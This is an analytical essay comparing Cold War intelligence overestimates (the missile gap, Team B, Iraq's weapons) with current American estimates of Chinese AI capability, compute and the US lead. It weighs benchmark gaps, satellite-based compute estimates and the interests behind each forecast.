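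Team B's own forecasts were poor. It expected the Soviet Union to have perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, when it had 235, and a mobile anti-missile system, which never appeared. It said the economy would not restrain the Soviet military build-up, just as Soviet leaders were slowing the growth of military spending. The CIA also overestimated that growth, putting it at 4 to 5 per cent a year until 1982, when its analysts lowered the figure to about 2 per cent.

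The panel found no sign that the Soviet Union had a new way to detect submarines without using sound, and Garthoff writes that it considered the lack of evidence ominous. SAC's briefers had reasoned in much the same way about missiles in monasteries, but the panel had a better excuse because the US Navy would not share its own data on the subject.

Stephen Rosen, a Harvard professor who commented on Garthoff's history, still thinks Team B was worthwhile. He argues that people rarely give up their assumptions voluntarily, and that Team B made analysts consider that Soviet leaders might value nuclear superiority more than Americans did. Betts agrees that open competition between rival assumptions could have been useful, but regrets that the exercise ended before the two sides had fully confronted each other. The panel was a weak test of whether alarm about Soviet power was justified, because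 most of its members were already alarmed.

From the late 1970s the official estimates were again too high. In every year from 1978 to 1985, even the lowest forecast of Soviet warheads exceeded the number deployed. According to Podvig's *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), some projections went as high as 14,000 ICBM warheads by the mid-1980s. The Soviet force had caught up with the 2,200 American ICBM warheads in the mid-1970s and was growing by about 500 a year, a rate that would have given it about 7,000 by then.

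The clearest swing in Garthoff's history is in the estimates of Soviet missile accuracy. The agencies underestimated it in the early 1970s, then overestimated it until 1983, after Soviet tests in late 1977 and early 1978 went better than expected. The change mattered because only an accurate missile could destroy a Minuteman in its silo. In 1974 the agencies expected the Minuteman force to become highly vulnerable between 1981 and 1985. In 1978 they moved this date up to 1980–81, and by the mid-1980s they had postponed it to the early 1990s.

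This case has an earlier error, a surprise and a jump that went too far, so it fits the theory better than the bomber gap does. Garthoff suggests that the analysts were "perhaps in part" overcompensating, but he gives more weight to the new tests and denies that Team B influenced the figures. The tests could have caused both a reasonable revision and an overcorrection, and the evidence does not show how much of the jump each explains.

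### Iraq's weapons

Iraq is another test of the overcorrection idea, with a more serious earlier miss. Before the Gulf War of 1991, Western intelligence services knew that Saddam Hussein wanted a nuclear bomb but did not know how far his engineers had got. After the war, international inspectors found a much larger programme than expected, with several methods of enriching uranium and important sites that the services had missed. In 1995 Iraq also admitted that it had hidden a biological weapons programme from the inspectors. In October 2002 the American agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion of 2003, searchers found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme.

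An official British inquiry under Lord Butler came close to calling this an overcorrection. The inquiry found "a tendency for assessments to be coloured by over-reaction to previous errors", according to a passage of its 2004 report reproduced by Global Policy Forum. It also warned that worst-case estimates could lose their caveats and become the accepted view. Readers of the December 1957 missile forecast had made a similar mistake when they took its figure of 500 for a prediction.

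The timing of the American estimates is harder to explain as overcorrection. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2004), they remained fairly reasonable until 2002. Early that year the agencies still thought that war and inspections had destroyed most of Iraq's weapons. They had no direct evidence that any chemical or biological weapons remained, though they judged that some might. Their assessment changed in the October estimate, eleven years after the surprise and nearly four years after the inspectors had left. The Carnegie Endowment uses this timing to argue against inquiries that blamed analysts and spared political leaders.

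By then, the attacks of 11 September 2001 had made American officials much more afraid of underestimating a threat, and President George W. Bush's government was preparing its case for war. The fear could have raised the estimates without any new information about Iraq, just as raising *k* from 1 to 4 moves the best estimate from 50 missiles to 200. But the agencies wrote that Iraq had the weapons, rather than presenting their conclusions as a margin of safety.

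The old error probably mattered most in how analysts treated missing evidence. Iraq had hidden weapons programmes from inspectors before, so when analysts found nothing in the late 1990s, they could suppose it was hiding them again. That history gave them much better grounds than the Air Force had for its theory of concealed missiles. But in both cases, the assumption meant that an unsuccessful search could count for little against the belief that the weapons existed.

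## The comparison with American fears of Chinese AI

Some writers have compared American fears of Chinese artificial intelligence (AI) with the missile gap. Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, uses the comparison in a dispute over pacing, the proposal that American companies slow their work on the most advanced AI. Opponents say pacing would let China win the AI race. Vagle answers that this argument "misreads Beijing's capabilities".

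*Do We Have an AI Gap?*, an opinion article in the trade press, describes China as a serious competitor that may be ahead in military and surveillance uses of AI, but warns that politicians who speak of a "gap" are really asking for more money and more speed.

### DeepSeek and Sputnik

In late January 2025 the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released R1, a language model that performed nearly as well as the best American ones. *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) describes the reaction. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, told his colleagues that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment". Nvidia, the American company that designed the chips DeepSeek had used, lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day because investors feared that efficient models would need fewer chips. Xinhua, China's state news agency, celebrated an "arrival out of nowhere" that it said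 had put China in the lead.

The surprise was partly justified. R1 needed only a small fraction of the computing power that observers assumed its American rivals had used. According to Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, analysts had once put China 12 to 14 months behind. Raschka (2026) later calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that R1 came out 130 days after the first American model with an equal score, so anyone who believed in a year's lead had underestimated China.

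But R1 was still about four months behind, so Xinhua was wrong about the lead. The comparison with Sputnik overstates DeepSeek's achievement, because the Soviet Union did reach orbit first. Sputnik proved that the Soviet rocket worked, but it didn't show how many the Soviet Union would build. R1 likewise proved that a Chinese company could build a very good model, but it was weak evidence about how soon China would build the best one.

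It is hard to tell whether DeepSeek caused an overcorrection. Historians can follow the missile forecasts through a series of declassified official estimates, but no such series is public for Chinese AI.

Liu and Widder found that officials in both countries fitted DeepSeek's R1 model into arguments they were already making. DeepSeek had trained R1 on H800s, chips that Nvidia had weakened to comply with American export controls. A House of Representatives committee treated R1 as evidence that chips were getting past the controls, while Xinhua's website treated it as evidence that the controls had failed. Liu and Widder conclude that the race "is not a fact that the commentary describes". That is too strong if it means that nobody can measure which country has the better models, because several groups do.

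### The case that China is catching up

People who worry about China can cite two releases from 2026 as well as the one from 2025. The Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reported analysts' view that the model could narrow the gap with the United States within "weeks". Moonshot released its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October. According to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026), the testing company Artificial Analysis gave the new model 55 points, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (53) and behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (58).

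A second argument concerns how widely Chinese AI spreads, so tests showing that American models are better do not rebut it. In an opinion article, Daily Caller (2025) warned that the United States "risks losing" because China, rather than trying to build the best AI, wants to spread good, cheap AI so widely that the rest of the world comes to depend on it. Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, add that China is building power stations fast enough to help it narrow the gap, since data centres need enormous amounts of electricity.

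Others think Americans habitually underestimate China. The Spectator's *The frightening advance of China's military capabilities* proposes "DeepSeek" as a word for the shock of discovering that China has caught up with, or even passed, the West. Vagle warns of the opposite mistake, and American intelligence has made both. It expected the Soviet atomic bomb years later than it came, and it later expected Soviet missiles years too soon.

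### What the tests show

Most of the best Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. The best American models are closed, and users can reach them only through the company's service. Outsiders can still give both kinds the same tests. Raschka takes an open model's score and finds the first day a public closed model did as well. By this measure, on 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind.

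The research group Epoch AI has made similar comparisons for over a year and lists them in *Open-weight models*. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an American government agency, directly compared the best public models of the two countries. Its British counterpart, UK AISI, published its first comparison of hacking skills in the *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

| Source | Date | Skill tested | Months behind |
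|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | general | about 3 |
| CAISI | April 2026 | general | about 8 |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | general | about 4 |
| UK AISI | mid-2026 | hacking | 4–7 |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | hacking | 6–7 |
| Raschka | December 2026 | general | about 3 |

These figures disagree partly because they measure different things. Chinese models do worse at hacking than their general scores suggest. In July UK AISI and CAISI (2026) jointly examined Kimi K3, partly by giving models a known software flaw and asking them to build a working attack. Shen (2026) reported in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent overall, while the leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent. Mantell and Stewart (2026) caution in *The Epoch Brief* that some of Epoch's hacking scores come from only a few tests.

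The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 sets of test questions and found a gap of four to six months on the public sets, but eight to ten months on the private ones. Developers may have tuned their models to the public questions, or the answers may have got into the training data. If so, public scores overstate the open models' ability, and the true gap is closer to CAISI's eight months than to Raschka's three.

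The size of the gap also depends on the date it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published it on 4 November and 93 days behind 29 days later, although neither the model nor the score it had matched had changed. On Raschka's measure, the gap grows by one day each day until the next good open model appears, then drops suddenly.

Opinion seems to follow the same pattern. The Chinese commentator She Zongming (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, recalls that Chinese companies released no flagship model in the more than two months between Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro, and that many people began to doubt they could keep up. The pause in Soviet ICBM tests in 1958 similarly divided American analysts.

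Judging by released models, the comparison with the missile gap fails in one important respect. Most of the Soviet missiles that Americans feared did not exist, whereas the Chinese models that alarmed people do exist, as anyone with enough hardware can check by downloading one.

### What outsiders cannot test

Tests of public models leave out unreleased ones. In The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*, Carlos Perez of the security company TrustedSec points out that China has unreleased models, so outsiders have "limited visibility into their true capabilities". Raschka gives the same caveat about every laboratory. Since American companies also have unreleased models, the real gap could be larger or smaller than the gap between public models.

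Computing power is easier to estimate because computers take up space and give off heat. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, studied one of China's largest AI data centres from satellite photographs. They counted the cooling units on and around the buildings, estimated how much heat these could remove, and used that to estimate the electrical power of the computers inside. They left out one group of buildings that had too little cooling for AI chips. Another image showed what looked like vapour above a cooling tower, a sign that the building was operating.

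Because no photograph showed the chips, Cottier and Bye inferred them from Huawei's sales. Assuming four months between sale and use, they estimated computing power equal to 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The largest American site, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much.

Like Cottier and Bye's estimate, the Air Force's bomber forecast started from a building and multiplied one assumption by another. But Cottier and Bye were estimating what exists now rather than what a factory might produce in five years, and they published an uncertainty range of 36,000 to 141,000. Even at the top of that range, Colossus 2 would be about eight times as large.

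Other figures also suggest a large American lead in computing power. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 per cent to China. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. Vagle's comparison looks strongest here. Anyone forecasting that China will soon overtake the United States in computing power would need a reason to expect very rapid change.

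However, Chinese companies also rent computers abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts this foreign capacity at about a million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. A million H100s is about 12 times the capacity of the site Cottier and Bye studied. Satellites ended the missile gap because every Soviet ICBM launcher stood on Soviet soil. An analyst who counted only the data centres inside China would estimate far too low, the opposite of the mistake made in 1957.

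Intentions are the hardest thing to estimate, as they were in the 1950s. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* expects China to concentrate its chips in huge clusters so that at least one laboratory can nearly match the Americans, and to conceal both its strengths and its weaknesses. The *Daily Caller* article assumes that China is not competing to build the best model. The two cannot both be full accounts of Chinese policy, and an American who thinks the best model is what matters may too readily assume that Chinese leaders agree.

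One remedy is to read what Chinese experts write for each other. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* collects the problems Chinese defence specialists see in their country's military AI, and says that foreign assessments often miss these problems.

### Who gains from the estimates

High estimates of Chinese AI help people who want money or fewer restrictions. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* gives an example from 2021, when a national commission led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, warned that China's progress "should concern all Americans". The commission, many of whose members came from the tech industry, called for more federal research money, a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending and closer ties with commercial suppliers.

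Singh (2026) argues in *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point* that nobody outside the AI laboratories can measure who is winning, so the numbers come from people who profit from them. This is true of unreleased models but not of public ones, which researchers with no model to sell have tested repeatedly.

Chinese companies and state media gain from high estimates of Chinese AI, much as Khrushchev gained from high estimates of Soviet forces. In Moonshot's own tests, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored about as well as the best American models.

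Low estimates of Chinese AI help people who favour pacing, because a long American lead makes slowing down look safe. They also help American companies that sell closed models and officials who want to show that export controls work. CAISI, which reported one of the longest leads, studies the adoption of foreign systems and exists partly to advance American leadership in AI, so its interest does not lie in making China look strong. That is no reason to reject its figure, especially as the private test questions gave a similar one.

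An AI company has reasons to argue both ways, since it would like customers to believe it is ahead and the government to believe the lead is worth protecting. In Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic said that American companies remained six to nine months ahead and that this "really matters".

### What a lead of months is worth

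In the 1950s analysts could at least calculate what a lead in missiles would do to SAC's bases, but nobody has a similar calculation for a lead in AI. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* finds that neither governments nor companies have a clear idea of what "winning" would look like.

Chhabra gives the example of hacking, where a country with much better tools for several months could find weaknesses in an opponent's systems, or repair its own, before the opponent had the same ability. *The Cipher Brief* argues that for military power in general, a lead of three to seven months would be too short to use, because armed forces need years to absorb new technology. Both may be right, since an intelligence agency can use a new hacking tool much sooner than an army can reorganise itself around AI.

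A model that is behind can also be dangerous. Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3, a Chinese open model, the published security fixes for the Firefox browser before users had received them. The model used the fixes to identify the flaws and built working attacks on six versions, at about $1,000 each.

The strongest reason to fear losing a short lead is the belief that the first country to build AI of a certain power would gain a lasting advantage. The Asia Society paper argues instead that AI has no single finish line and that competitors will copy each advance. It notes that the American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. If the paper is wrong, a lead of a few months at the right moment could matter more than a lead of hundreds of missiles would have.

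The size of the lead matters to the dispute over pacing. If both countries are advancing at the same speed and American companies then slow to half speed while Chinese companies do not, China catches up after twice the original lead. That is about six months on Raschka's figure and sixteen on CAISI's. If the American companies slow by only a quarter, China catches up after four times the lead, or about one year on Raschka's figure and nearly three on CAISI's.

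But Chinese companies might slow down too. American companies accuse them of distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one, and a company that relies on this has less to learn from when the better models stop improving. Moonshot says Kimi K3's progress came from its own design. She Zongming thinks K3.1 Pro supports this, because it appeared after American companies had strengthened their defences against copying. That is some evidence, though Moonshot could have collected answers earlier or found a way round the defences. If Chinese progress depends heavily on American models, the United States would lose less of its lead through pacing than the calculation implies.
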